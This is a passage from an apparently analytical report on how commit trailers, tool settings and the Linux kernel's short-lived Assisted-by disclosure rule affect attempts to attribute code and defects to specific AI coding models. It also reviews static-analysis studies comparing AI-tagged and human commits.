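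A rebase moves commits onto the end of the main history one at a time. GitHub's version keeps the commits separate, so their trailers should survive, but it replaces the committer and gives each commit a new identifier, as GitHub's *Pull request merges* explains. AIDev recognises most of Cursor's pull requests by the committer `cursoragent`, and a rebase would erase that name from the main history. GitHub also can't carry over verified signatures, which are the best evidence that Copilot's cloud agent made a commit. Developers who rebase on their own computers may lose the trailers too, because they can combine commits or rewrite messages.

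Researchers can recover some of these tags from the pull request, which usually still shows the original commits. The title-and-description format puts the pull request's number on the first line of the squash message. Reading the original commits takes extra requests to GitHub for every merge, but it is the only way to find out which of them had a tag.

Keeping every trailer can instead attribute human-written code to a model. Suppose a pull request contains nine human commits of 50 lines each and one 20-line commit by Claude Sonnet 5. If the squash message keeps the model's trailer, all 470 lines are attributed to the model. Any bug in the human-written lines then counts against the model, and the model's exposure is 23.5 times the correct value.

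AI reviewers lose far fewer tags than AI authors. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studied pull requests that one AI product wrote and the same or another product reviewed. They accepted as evidence either a characteristic piece of text, such as Claude Code's trailer, or an account that the tool's maker controls. They began with 4,563,819 pull requests that might be AI-written and excluded 38.0%. For nearly all of the excluded pull requests, the only evidence was the name of the branch, the separate line of work that holds the proposed changes. A prefix such as `codex/` suggests Codex, but any user can type it.

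AI reviewers are easier to identify than AI authors. The main AI reviewers post under their makers' accounts, while identifying many AI authors depends on text that the tool may not write and a merge may delete. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb set aside only 590 of 4,141,598 reviews. They report that 8.8% of the AI-written pull requests they identified had an AI review, and they warn that this describes only the work they could attribute. The imbalance also affects defect studies, because an AI-written change that has lost its tag but kept its Copilot review looks like human code that an AI checked. A comparison of human code with and without AI review will therefore include some AI-written code in both groups.

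### Settings that remove or blur a tag

One line in a settings file can turn off a tool's tag. In Claude Code, the line is `"attribution": false`. In the command-line version of Codex, an empty value for `commit_attribution` does the same, according to Vaughan. VelvetShark's *TIL*, a guide on a developer's personal site, gives ordinary reasons, such as an employer's rules on contributions or not wanting an AI in one's list of contributors. Other developers deliberately conceal their use of AI.

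Committing the Claude Code settings file to a repository applies the setting to everyone who uses Claude Code there, and a company can impose it on all its staff. Tags therefore don't go missing at random. Losing a tenth of the trailers at random would hardly change a defect rate, but if companies with strict review turn trailers off, the sample loses some of the most carefully checked code.

Claude Code before version 2.1.281 rejects the value `false` and ignores the whole settings file that contains it, according to Anthropic. A developer with an old version may therefore keep adding trailers after colleagues' trailers have stopped. Earlier commits keep their trailers, so a project's tags can end abruptly while its use of Claude Code continues. Researchers can search repositories for a committed settings file with this value and treat untagged commits made after it was added as unknown,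 but they can't see the settings that developers keep on their own machines.

Some tags are missing even though nobody decided to leave them out. If a developer lets Claude Code edit the files but commits them by hand, Claude Code doesn't write the commit message and so can't add its trailer. In the affected weeks of 2026, Visual Studio Code could have wrongly credited such a commit to Copilot. Developers with their own git routines can also turn off Claude Code's built-in instructions for writing commits, which probably removes the request for a trailer too.

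When users customize a tag's wording, the tag often no longer names the model. In Claude Code, custom attribution text replaces the line that names the model. Codex inserts a custom string exactly as the user typed it, so if a team includes a model's name and forgets to change it after an upgrade, every later commit will credit the old model. Of the 448 advisories that Segal and colleagues linked to AI through a commit's message or account, 31 had only a general phrase such as "AI-assisted", which identifies neither the tool nor the model.

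### Trailers that anyone can type

Git doesn't check trailers, and GitHub adds little protection because it links a commit to an account whenever the commit contains that account's email address. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) describes how attackers have used this to make their commits to open-source libraries look like someone else's work. A developer may also misattribute code by accident, by reusing an old commit message as a template and leaving in a trailer that names a model that had nothing to do with the new code.

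Developers' own cryptographic signatures would help only a little. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and that 72.1% of projects had no signed commits at all. A signature also shows only that the holder of a key approved the commit and its message, not that the model named in the trailer wrote the code.

Segal and colleagues therefore treat every tag as a declaration. They found a bot account as author or committer for only four of their advisories, while commit messages supported 447. A search program can also misread a correct trailer. Two human contributors in their data had the first name Devin, and the search mistook their co-author trailers for those of the AI agent Devin. This affected 32 advisories for one contributor and a single advisory for the other. Without the manual check, they would have linked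 the agent to about 36 advisories instead of three.

Quotations cause similar confusion, but rarely. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that 98 of about 4.1 million review entries matched more than one agent, usually because one agent had quoted another's trailer. That is too few to affect most results, but a single contributor whose name is mistaken for an agent's can distort them more, especially in a small study of vulnerabilities.

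### What a correct tag leaves out

A genuine trailer covers the whole commit, whatever share of it the AI wrote. If a developer writes 400 lines and Claude adds a 20-line test, then commits everything, all 420 lines carry the tag. The tag also covers human-written code when a developer rewrites most of the model's code and keeps the trailer.

The AI named in a tag may not have written any of the program itself. Two of the advisories in *Agents on the Patch Path* credit CodeRabbit, a tool that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb describe as purely a reviewer, so the credit may reflect a suggestion that a human accepted. Segal and colleagues recommend a structured record that separates writing code from reviewing, testing and documenting it. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026), a Linux kernel developer, showed a simple version of this in a mailing-list reply: `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. This describes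 the AI's role far better than a co-author trailer does, but Ryabitsev deliberately left out the model's name. A study of models would need both the role and the name, preferably for each file.

Several models can also contribute to one commit, as when Claude Code hands work to subagents. Anthropic's "dynamic workflows", which use multiple agents, are on by default except on the Pro plan, and the usual guideline is to use fewer than ten agents. A separate option, off by default, lets the main model consult an "advisor" at least as capable as itself. If Sonnet writes and commits code on Opus's advice, the default trailer names only Sonnet. The code may be better than Sonnet would have written alone, which would lower Sonnet's measured defect rate.

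Switching models mid-session can make a commit credit the wrong model, even when the user didn't intend to switch. Claude Code's `/fast` command gives quicker responses, but only some models support it, and a user who runs it from an unsupported model normally moves to Opus. If Sonnet has already written the code, a commit made after the switch will credit Opus. Similarly, if a user moved to a cheaper model just to make the commit, the cheaper model would get credit for code that a more expensive one wrote. In both cases, the commit looks the same as if one model had done all the work.

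Researchers could settle some of these questions with session logs, like those that Copilot's cloud agent links to. By default, Claude Code adds a session link to commits from cloud sessions and remotely controlled sessions. But researchers need permission to read private logs, and an ordinary Claude Code session on a developer's own computer leaves no link.

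## When projects ask contributors to declare AI use

Most coding tools leave out the model's name by default, so projects that want it have to ask contributors. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, asked for it in a disclosure tag for nine months in 2026 and then stopped.

### The kernel's rule

Linux kernel developers email their changes, called patches, to the maintainers of each part of the kernel, who review and apply them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, then merges the maintainers' work into the main history. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed at their 2025 summit that a human must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their use of tools. Sasha Levin, the developer who had pushed for a written consensus, offered to draft one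 but did not promise to enforce it.

Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, first put the rules in the kernel's top-level README file. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, suggested a separate file. He waited about two weeks for objections to the new version, then applied it on 6 January 2026, commenting "Nobody screamed". Torvalds merged it on 10 February, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

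The Linux kernel project's rule says AI-assisted contributions "should" carry the line `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, followed by the names of any specialised analysis tools. Its stated purpose was to help the project track AI's changing role in development. In principle, the format was close to ideal for a study of models, because it put the tool and the model version in one fixed place, regardless of which company made them.

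In practice, the tags were much less uniform. At first the kernel's patch checker reported the new tag as an error because it expected an email address. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, proposed a fix. Another proposed fix, *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch*, checked only the tag's format, so it accepted "GitHub Copilot:Claude Opus 4.6" and "Copilot Github:claude-3-opus", but also "FOO:BAR.baz". A researcher would have to combine different spellings of the same model and discard names that don't identify a model.

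In February, senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman tagged a patch with `gkh_clanker_2000`. Kicinski (2026), in *[PATCH net] nfc* replied that names like this could not help research into problems with AI coding tools. Kicinski added that developers at companies keen on AI use many tools, which change too quickly for a tag to capture, and asked to strip the tags when applying Kroah-Hartman's patches.

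Contributors also didn't know how much AI help required a tag. In March, Theodore Ts'o described a borderline case in the thread *How should we handle using AI for reviewing commits?*. An AI review bot had found the problems that Ts'o's patch fixed. The code contained no AI output, but the commit message quoted the bot. If Ts'o had tagged the patch, a search for tags would have attributed human-written code to a model. In July, another developer asked where the threshold was. The rule made no distinction between two of the developer's examples, a patch that a model had written in one attempt and one that a person had carefully reviewed after a model wrote it.

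### The dispute over the tag

On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the tool and model names in disclosure tags with the single word "LLM", for large language model. Brauner, a kernel maintainer, complained that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies and that nobody had explained what the details were for. Brauner would have preferred to end disclosure entirely, because most people outside the core contributors ignored the rule and the tags' legal status was unclear.

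Ts'o gave a more practical reason for making the model's name optional. Some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. So the tags could have missed the newest models even if every contributor had complied.

The next day, Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement in a patch titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). Kroah-Hartman replied that the project should get people to follow the rule instead. Kroah-Hartman wanted a warning that an AI had been involved but didn't care which one, and told anyone worried about advertising to "make up a name". A supporter of the tag in the same thread had no interest in statistics and only wanted to know how to review the patch in hand. Even people who wanted to keep the tag showed little support for requiring the model's name, the detail that matters most for comparing models.

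One developer argued that collecting data for a vague purpose usually turns out badly, and that the project could bring back a detailed tag if a clear need appeared. This approach is sensible for maintainers, but it doesn't work for measuring defects, because a flaw may take years to surface and by then nobody can reconstruct which model wrote the code.

The case for keeping a permanent record depends largely on those later discoveries. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that without tags it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. It also argues that US copyright protection depends on disclosing which parts of a work are AI-generated, so hiding them could make the kernel's licence unenforceable. The tag would have helped little with the copyright problem, because it covered a whole commit and didn't mark the AI-written lines.

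A record of AI use could also have helped explain changes in the kernel's development. In August, Torvalds attributed an unusually large number of fixes partly to AI review tools, and in September he joked that AI had made another test release so big. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* found that tooling, mostly test infrastructure, made up about 20% of that release's changes. Counting the commits tagged as AI-assisted would have given only a minimum for AI's share.

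Much of the argument was about where to put the information. Brauner said details useful only during review were noise in the permanent history. Others suggested that contributors explain how they had used AI in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Supporters of the tag replied that a standard line is far easier to search for than a vague paragraph. David Hildenbrand, another maintainer, thought the tag helped little, because reviewers couldn't tell from a missing tag whether anyone had used AI, and the tag didn't explain how AI had been used. Ryabitsev's labels for AI's role would have solved only the second problem.

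Enforcement was harder still. One participant pointed out that contributors can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise, so the rule penalises those who disclose. Someone replied that contributors caught hiding it lose the maintainers' trust, which kernel development depends on. Losing that trust is a much stronger deterrent for someone who expects to send patches for years than for someone who sends only one, so regular contributors will probably be overrepresented among commits tagged as involving AI.

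Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reposted Brauner's shorter tag on 22 July but was nervous about applying it without a consensus. Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. A contributor could therefore follow the rule and still leave no record of AI use.

### From five per cent to removal

In a July reply to Brauner, a former member of the kernel's technical advisory board counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and said the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

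In October, Levin, who had written the rule, proposed removing it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by then, about 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in the 7.3 cycle carried the tag. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. The tagged share had roughly doubled since July, which could reflect more AI use or better compliance.

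Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI use even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied with an attack on tool restrictions in general, which he compared to forbidding developers to use compilers. His objection applies more to banning AI than to disclosing it, since a contributor can disclose a tool and still use it freely.

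AI had meanwhile become a normal part of reviewing the kernel. Kicinski announced in August that the project had a budget for Meta's models and was running several leading models on each patch (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). If a tag covered every kind of AI help, including review, it would soon apply to nearly every patch and would no longer help tell them apart.

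*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) dates the removal to 13 October. The removal commit records the 10% figure, adds that "actual LLM use is far more widespread", and gives the maintainers' conclusion that the tag provided no reliable signal. Linuxiac still described the change as unmerged on 16 October. Both could be right, because the change may have been waiting in Corbet's documentation branch, where Levin's original rule spent five weeks before Torvalds merged it.

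Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstated the change. LPAR quotes a report by LWN, a news site for Linux developers, that maintainers still want contributors to explain in the cover letter how they made a patch. Git doesn't store that letter with the commit, so a researcher would have to find the original email and match it to the code. This is easier when the commit includes the email's identifier, as Corbet's version of Brauner's patch did. The cover letter also has no required format and may not name a model.

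The 10% figure allows a rough estimate of how much AI use the tag missed. If developers used AI on half of the commits in the 7.3 cycle, the tag covered at most 20% of AI-assisted commits, and about 44% of untagged commits were also AI-assisted. If tagged and untagged AI code were equally defective, comparing tagged with untagged code would then understate the difference in defect rates between AI-assisted and other code by about 44%. If developers used AI on 90% of commits, the tag covered about 11% of AI-assisted commits.

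Studies that include October 2026 also need to account for the rule change, because a fall in tagged kernel commits after that month would not mean that developers were using less AI.

### What the tag showed about bug fixes

Beale used the kernel's history to study how quickly developers find and repair defects. Under Beale's direction, Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 did the analysis, and Fable 5.2 wrote almost all of the paper's text. Beale used the kernel's `Fixes:` trailer, which names the earlier commit that a fix repairs, to calculate how often code of a given age needed fixing and compare 2026 with earlier years.

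From July to September 2026, code more than six months old received 3.9 times as many fixes as expected for its age, based on rates from 2018 to 2025. After allowing for better record-keeping, Beale puts the increase at about threefold. Beale concludes that people were finding defects in the old code faster. The code itself can't have got worse, since developers had written it years earlier.

The disclosure tag gives some evidence of AI's role in this. The table groups fixes to code more than six months old by how experienced the author was. Established authors had written at least five fixes in the previous two years, and first-time authors had never contributed to the kernel before.

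| Author of the fix | Fixes, Oct–Dec 2025 | Fixes, Jul–Sep 2026 | With declared AI use, Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 1,500 | 2,888 | 783 (27%) |
| Occasional | 637 | 2,146 | 598 (28%) |
| First-time | 258 | 3,149 | 1,076 (34%) |
| All | 2,395 | 8,183 | 2,457 (30%) |

Only six of the fixes in the earlier quarter declared AI use. Most of that quarter fell before Levin drafted the rule, so the tags don't measure how fast AI use grew. The later fixes that declared AI equal 42% of the increase. Without them, and before correcting for record-keeping, old code would still have received about 2.7 times the expected number of fixes. Undeclared AI use may account for much of the remainder, but this can't be confirmed from the tags. Beale calls the evidence that AI caused the rise strong but circumstantial.

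In the table, 34% of fixes by first-time authors have a tag declaring AI use, compared with 27% of fixes by established authors. This could still be consistent with Brauner's view that few people outside the core disclosed AI use, because the share of fixes with a tag depends on both how many authors used AI and how many of those users declared it. For example, these shares would result if 90% of first-time authors used AI and 38% of those users declared it, while 45% of established authors used AI and 60% of those users declared it.

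The tag was also about three times as common on these fixes as on all commits in the 7.3 cycle, although the periods don't match exactly. AI tools may be especially useful for finding old bugs, or people who use them for this may be more willing to disclose it. Whatever the reason, tagged kernel commits include a disproportionately large share of fixes, so they are not a fair sample of AI-written code.

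The tag doesn't show what the AI did in those repairs either. Beale notes that the AI may have found the bug, traced its origin, written the patch or only checked it. Suppose a model correctly finds an old memory error and a person writes a faulty fix. A study that counted the tagged commit as the model's code would attribute the person's mistake to the model.

Some comparisons hold despite this ambiguity. Fixes with declared AI use had a median size of 7 lines, about the same as other fixes, so contributors were not inflating the count by splitting AI-assisted work into smaller patches. Declared use ranged from 28% to 38% across the main core areas of the kernel and was 29% in drivers, the code that controls hardware. Some maintainers may still have been removing tags that summer, but tags remained in all of these areas.

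The number of follow-up fixes within 90 days also fell, from 0.044 per CVE fix in 2025 to 0.025 per CVE fix written from May to August 2026. AI may have helped people write better fixes. But reviewers may have been too busy with old code to notice faults in the new fixes, or the mix of authors or the recording of follow-ups may have changed. These figures combine fixes with and without declared AI use, so they don't show that AI-assisted fixes were better. If reviewers were too busy, the missing corrections should appear within one to two years.

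### Private disclosure and bans

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many computers. According to the LWN report that Pinchart quoted on the kernel list in July, its contributors must disclose AI assistance but must not list an AI as co-author or add trailers such as "assisted-by" to commits. If everyone complies, reviewers can still learn about the AI use, but researchers who search only the commits would classify all of the project's AI-assisted code as human. They would have to read the pull requests instead, and the disclosures there needn't name the model.

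Other projects forbid or restrict AI code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024. The next month, the operating system NetBSD began requiring written approval from its core team before anyone commits AI-generated code. Posch writes that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions, but gives no count. Traces of coding agents are widespread on GitHub, so it is unlikely that most projects ban AI code outright.

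A ban on AI code removes nearly all AI tags, but it may not remove all the AI code. Contributors who break the ban have a strong reason to delete the trailer a tool adds by default, because it would probably get their change rejected. The project's recent code may therefore look like a clean human baseline while containing some of the AI code that is hardest to detect.

### Who mentions AI, and how others respond

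Developers face the same choice in projects without a rule. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) describes two opposing pressures on them, the value open-source communities place on openness and the fear that others will judge AI-generated code more harshly. Some developers may also find it hard to say how much a model contributed after a long exchange of suggestions and edits.

Kraishan studied 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub repositories, dated from January 2023 to December 2025, and classified how their messages described AI's role. The messages explicitly credited AI in 29.5% of all the commits, but the share was 80.5% for commits connected with Claude and 9.0% for those connected with Copilot. Claude Code adds a trailer crediting Claude by default, which probably explains much of this difference, so the figures don't show that Claude users are more candid.

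Explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025. Kraishan interprets this trend as communities adapting to AI, but Claude Code and its default commit trailer arrived during the same period. A new default can change millions of commit messages even if contributors' opinions about disclosure stay the same.

Commits that explicitly credited AI received 23% more questions and 21% more comments than other commits in the sample, while the tone of the responses stayed neutral. Kraishan interprets this as curiosity rather than hostility. The choice of tool was 20 to 30 times as important as explicit credit in predicting the response. Nearly all the commits mentioned AI in some way, so the comparison is mainly between clear and vague mentions. It doesn't show the effects of choosing between disclosing AI use and keeping quiet, the choice that worried the kernel developers.

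If disclosure attracts more questions, it could also affect defect counts. Reviewers may catch more mistakes before merging tagged code, or look harder for bugs in it afterwards. The kernel maintainers who defended the tag wanted it so that they could review AI-assisted patches differently.

The study can't provide a disclosure rate because Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for words such as "copilot", "chatgpt", "claude" and "ai generated". This search could not find a commit whose author used AI without mentioning it. Kraishan reports AI use in 95.2% of the sample, but this mostly reflects the search terms. Suppose developers make 1,000 commits with AI help, mention AI in 100 of them and give it explicit credit in 30. The search could find only the 100, and the study would report 30% explicit disclosure when the true rate was 3%.

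Even the average rate of explicit credit among commits that mention AI depends on the search. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for each search term, and common words such as "copilot" often reached that limit, so the number of commits for each tool doesn't reflect how often people mention it. At Kraishan's rates for the two tools, explicit credit would average 45% in a sample split equally between Claude and Copilot, but 16% in one with nine Copilot commits for every Claude commit. The study also left out repositories created after 2022 and those with fewer than 100 stars, so it missed the new projects where coding agents are most common.

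To measure disclosure, researchers would have to choose commits without looking at their messages and then find out by other means which ones involved AI. They could use session logs from volunteers, but people who agree to share their logs may also be more willing than most to disclose AI use.

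## Static analysis of tagged commits

Static analysis lets researchers look for flaws in tagged commits without waiting for anyone to report a bug. A program called an analyser inspects the code without running it and gives a warning wherever it finds a suspect pattern. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 302,579 tagged commits in 6,299 GitHub repositories.

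### Scanning before and after each commit

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub's public event records from January 2024 to March 2026 for AI tags in account names, author details and co-author trailers. They found matches in 587,118 repositories, of which 12,770 had at least 100 stars. They then searched the full history of every branch in those 12,770 repositories and kept the five tools with more than 10,000 tagged commits: Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. Codex is absent, probably because few of its commits carry a tag. The study covers only production code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, excluding tests, documentation and configuration files.

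Most projects already contain many warnings, and a single scan wouldn't show which commits caused them. The team therefore scanned each changed file just before and just after the commit. They used ESLint and Pylint to find correctness issues and code smells (patterns that make code harder to maintain), and Semgrep to find security issues.

The next step was to match the two lists of warnings. A warning counted as old if the same rule gave the same message at the same or a nearby line in both scans. A new warning was attributed to the commit only if it was on a line that the commit had changed. A warning from the first scan with no match in the second counted as fixed.

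Suppose a file has warnings on lines 40 and 90, and a tagged commit inserts three lines at the top, one of which uses an undefined variable. A scan after the commit gives warnings on lines 2, 43 and 93. The last two are the old warnings moved down three lines, so the commit has introduced one issue.

The method compares files one at a time, so when an AI tool moves a function to another file, the function's old warnings count as fixed in the first file and introduced in the second. The method may also overcount fixes because, as the paper describes it, a fix doesn't have to be on a changed line. If a commit inserts 500 lines above an old warning, the warning may be too far from its original position to match and would then count as fixed.

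The tagged commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. Only 27,677 commits (9.1%) introduced any issue, and 5,142 (1.7%) introduced a security issue.

All 28,931 correctness issues came from just 1,650 commits, and 82% of the issues were undefined variables or references. A single missing import can trigger a warning everywhere the code uses the missing name, so there were probably far fewer mistakes than issues.

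Tagged commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI tools struggle with changes that require a deeper understanding of the program. A simpler possible explanation is that most active projects add more code than they delete. Human commits might therefore also introduce more security issues than they fix.

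The team also checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still there. The rate was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old, whereas older issues should have remained less often if developers were gradually repairing them. One possible reason is that the search covered every branch. An issue on an unmerged branch would be missing from the main version from the start, and the study would count it as gone although nobody had fixed it.

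### What the manual check covered

Two of the researchers read 99 of the issues and judged 85.9% to be real. If the issues were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 78% to 91%. But the sample came from commits whose tags the team had already verified by hand. If these were the 99 commits used to check the tags, only about nine would be expected to contain issues, so the 99 issues may come from very few commits.

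The figure is also weak evidence about security. At the overall rate of 4.7%, a sample of 99 would include about five security issues. Most of the rest would be code smells such as unused variables, which are easy to confirm. The paper reports that the method found 100% of real issues, but this was guaranteed because the sample contained only issues that the analysers had reported. The researchers didn't search the code for flaws that the analysers had missed.

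In a check of the same sample, 84.8% of the survival labels were correct. The reported accuracy, precision and recall together imply that the method labelled 45 of the 99 issues as surviving. That is twice the rate in the full dataset, which is further evidence that the sample was not typical.

### Two rankings of five tools

The table shows the results for each tool. The fifth column is the average number of issues per commit divided by the share of commits with at least one issue.

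| Tool | Tagged commits | Commits with an issue | Issues per commit | Issues per commit that has any | Security issues per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 | 17 | 10.3 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 | 15 | 9.0 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 | 9 | 4.3 |
| Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 | 17 | 4.5 |

Gemini has the highest share of commits with issues, but Claude has the most issues per commit. About 15 of every 100 Gemini commits have issues, with an average of nine per affected commit, compared with 11 or 12 of every 100 Claude commits and an average of 17. Copilot has the lowest share of commits with issues, but its affected commits have as many issues as Claude's. The shares in the table imply about 30,000 commits with issues, 9% more than the paper's total, so small differences between tools may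 not be reliable.

Neither ranking adjusts for commit size. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 61 for Devin and 76 for Copilot. If Claude's commits are also larger, this could explain much of its high number of issues per commit.

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) show how much the size of a change can affect issue counts. They used another analyser, SonarQube, to scan Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by five AI agents. The average number of new issues per pull request ranged from 0.5 for Codex to 8.3 for Cursor. After they divided by the number of changed lines, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median remained higher. One pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues, and without it Cursor's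 average would have been 2.5.

The ranking is even less informative about models, because Liu and colleagues combine all versions of each tool. The Claude row includes every Claude model used in tagged commits up to March 2026. A researcher could use the default trailers to split much of this row by version, but not the Copilot or Cursor rows. Both of those tools can also run Claude models, so some of the difference between the Claude and Copilot rows may come from the tools rather than the models.

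### Comparing AI code with human code

Liu and colleagues have no human comparison group. They argue that a reliable one is hard to build because some AI use is untagged. Without one, the study can't show whether AI-written code is better or worse than human code. Finding an issue in 9.1% of commits would be a poor result if the human rate in the same projects were 4%, but a good one if it were 15%.

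Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, used a similar method with a human comparison group. They ran Semgrep before and after each commit in 182 repositories with both AI and human contributions, from May 2025 to May 2026. After adjusting for differences between repositories and file types, they found that tagged commits introduced 1.14 times as many security findings per changed line of source code as human commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe findings. Untagged AI code in the human group may have narrowed the gap.

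Kraishan found the opposite, with suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Codex, which had a low rate of 2.5%, accounted for 59% of the agents' pull requests, while Claude Code's rate was 9.5%. Much of the overall gap came from passwords and keys written directly into the code, which were more common in human pull requests. When Kraishan compared the number of patterns per line, the differences between each agent and humans were negligible.

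Xia and Miller's evidence on security warnings is better than Kraishan's because they adjusted for the amount of code and used a more developed set of rules. Kraishan searched for text patterns in eight categories. One early pattern, meant to find unsafe file paths, also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated that category's count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. Neither study gives a rate for any particular model.

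### Files that credit AI in a comment

Before coding agents were common, some developers credited AI in code comments. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". After removing duplicates, text files and files in most programming languages, they had 7,703 files, more than 90% of which credited ChatGPT.

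They scanned these files with CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, and counted warnings that matched an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weakness types. They excluded 586 files in which the search phrase was not in a comment, including 280 where the word "from" had matched an import statement. Of the remaining 7,117 files, 861 (12.1%) had at least one CWE warning.

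This 12.1% can't be compared with the 9.1% of commits in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. It covers whole files and counts only CWE warnings, while the 9.1% covers commits and also counts code smells. It also comes from a single scan, so it doesn't show who introduced each flaw. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything from the comment onwards as AI-written, but the first security warning came a median of 43 lines and a mean of 121 lines after the comment, so some of those warnings may be in code that a person wrote.

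The paper also compares the tools by lines of code per CWE warning, where higher is better. The table shows the published figures beside those obtained by dividing the paper's total lines by its total warnings.

| Language | ChatGPT, published | Copilot, published | ChatGPT, from totals | Copilot, from totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 399 | 1,739 | 229 | 163 |
| JavaScript | 932 | 393 | 271 | 320 |
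| TypeScript | 444 | 905 | 2,158 | 776 |

The better tool changes in all three languages. The published figures may be averages of per-file values, which would give a short file as much weight as a long one. Whatever the reason, the paper's advice to prefer Copilot for Python and TypeScript and ChatGPT for JavaScript isn't safe to follow. Copilot's TypeScript result depends on 17 warnings in two files.

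### Giving every model the same task

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by generating the code themselves. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares about 507,000 Python and Java functions that people wrote for public projects with versions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, all of which are now old. Each model received the function's description and usually its first line. The table shows the share of functions in which Semgrep found a security issue.

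| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% |

The researchers know exactly which model wrote each function, and every model had the same tasks, but the comparison still depends on whether security issues are counted per function or per line. Per function, Qwen's Python code looks almost as safe as the human code, but its functions average 4.5 lines and the human ones 12.7. Per line, Qwen's code has nearly four times as many security issues.

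A single rule can also account for much of a defect count. The human Python code had 429,247 general defects, compared with 185,110 in GPT-3.5's code. But 47% of the human defects came from one rule, which flags the use of parts of a program that programmers conventionally treat as internal. Such use is often deliberate. Without that rule, the human total falls to about 227,000.

However, unlike in ordinary use, the models couldn't see the rest of the project, run tests or correct their mistakes, and nobody reviewed their answers. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python functions, and a developer would be unlikely to commit an empty answer. The human code was finished work from public projects. Comparing it with the models' first drafts probably makes the models look worse than they would in practice.

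Newer tests of this kind show why combining model versions is a problem. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave 26 Python tasks to four Claude models and scanned the results with CodeQL and Bandit, a security analyser for Python. Before any attempt at repair, the scans averaged 0.82 findings per task for Opus 4.8, 1.09 for Sonnet 4.6, 1.44 for Sonnet 5 and 2.03 for Haiku 4.5. This range is slightly wider than the range across the five tools in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, although all four models come from one company. The tasks were designed to invite security mistakes, so the numbers don't predict how often these models make such mistakes in ordinary work.

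*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would test three named models on real tasks. The researchers will restore old projects to their state before a developer resolved a reported issue, ask an AI agent to resolve it, and compare the two solutions by static analysis. They will use only human commits from before 2021, to avoid hidden AI use in the comparison group. The AI's code will still not go through human review, and the study will measure how easy the code is to maintain, not how secure it is.

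### Why a warning is not a vulnerability

A warning can flag code that an attacker couldn't exploit. Liu and colleagues describe a Copilot commit that ran a system command in a way that can let attackers add their own commands. But the command was fixed text, so an attacker couldn't change it. Another Copilot commit inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which could let an attacker read or change the data. Both count as security issues, but the second is far more dangerous.

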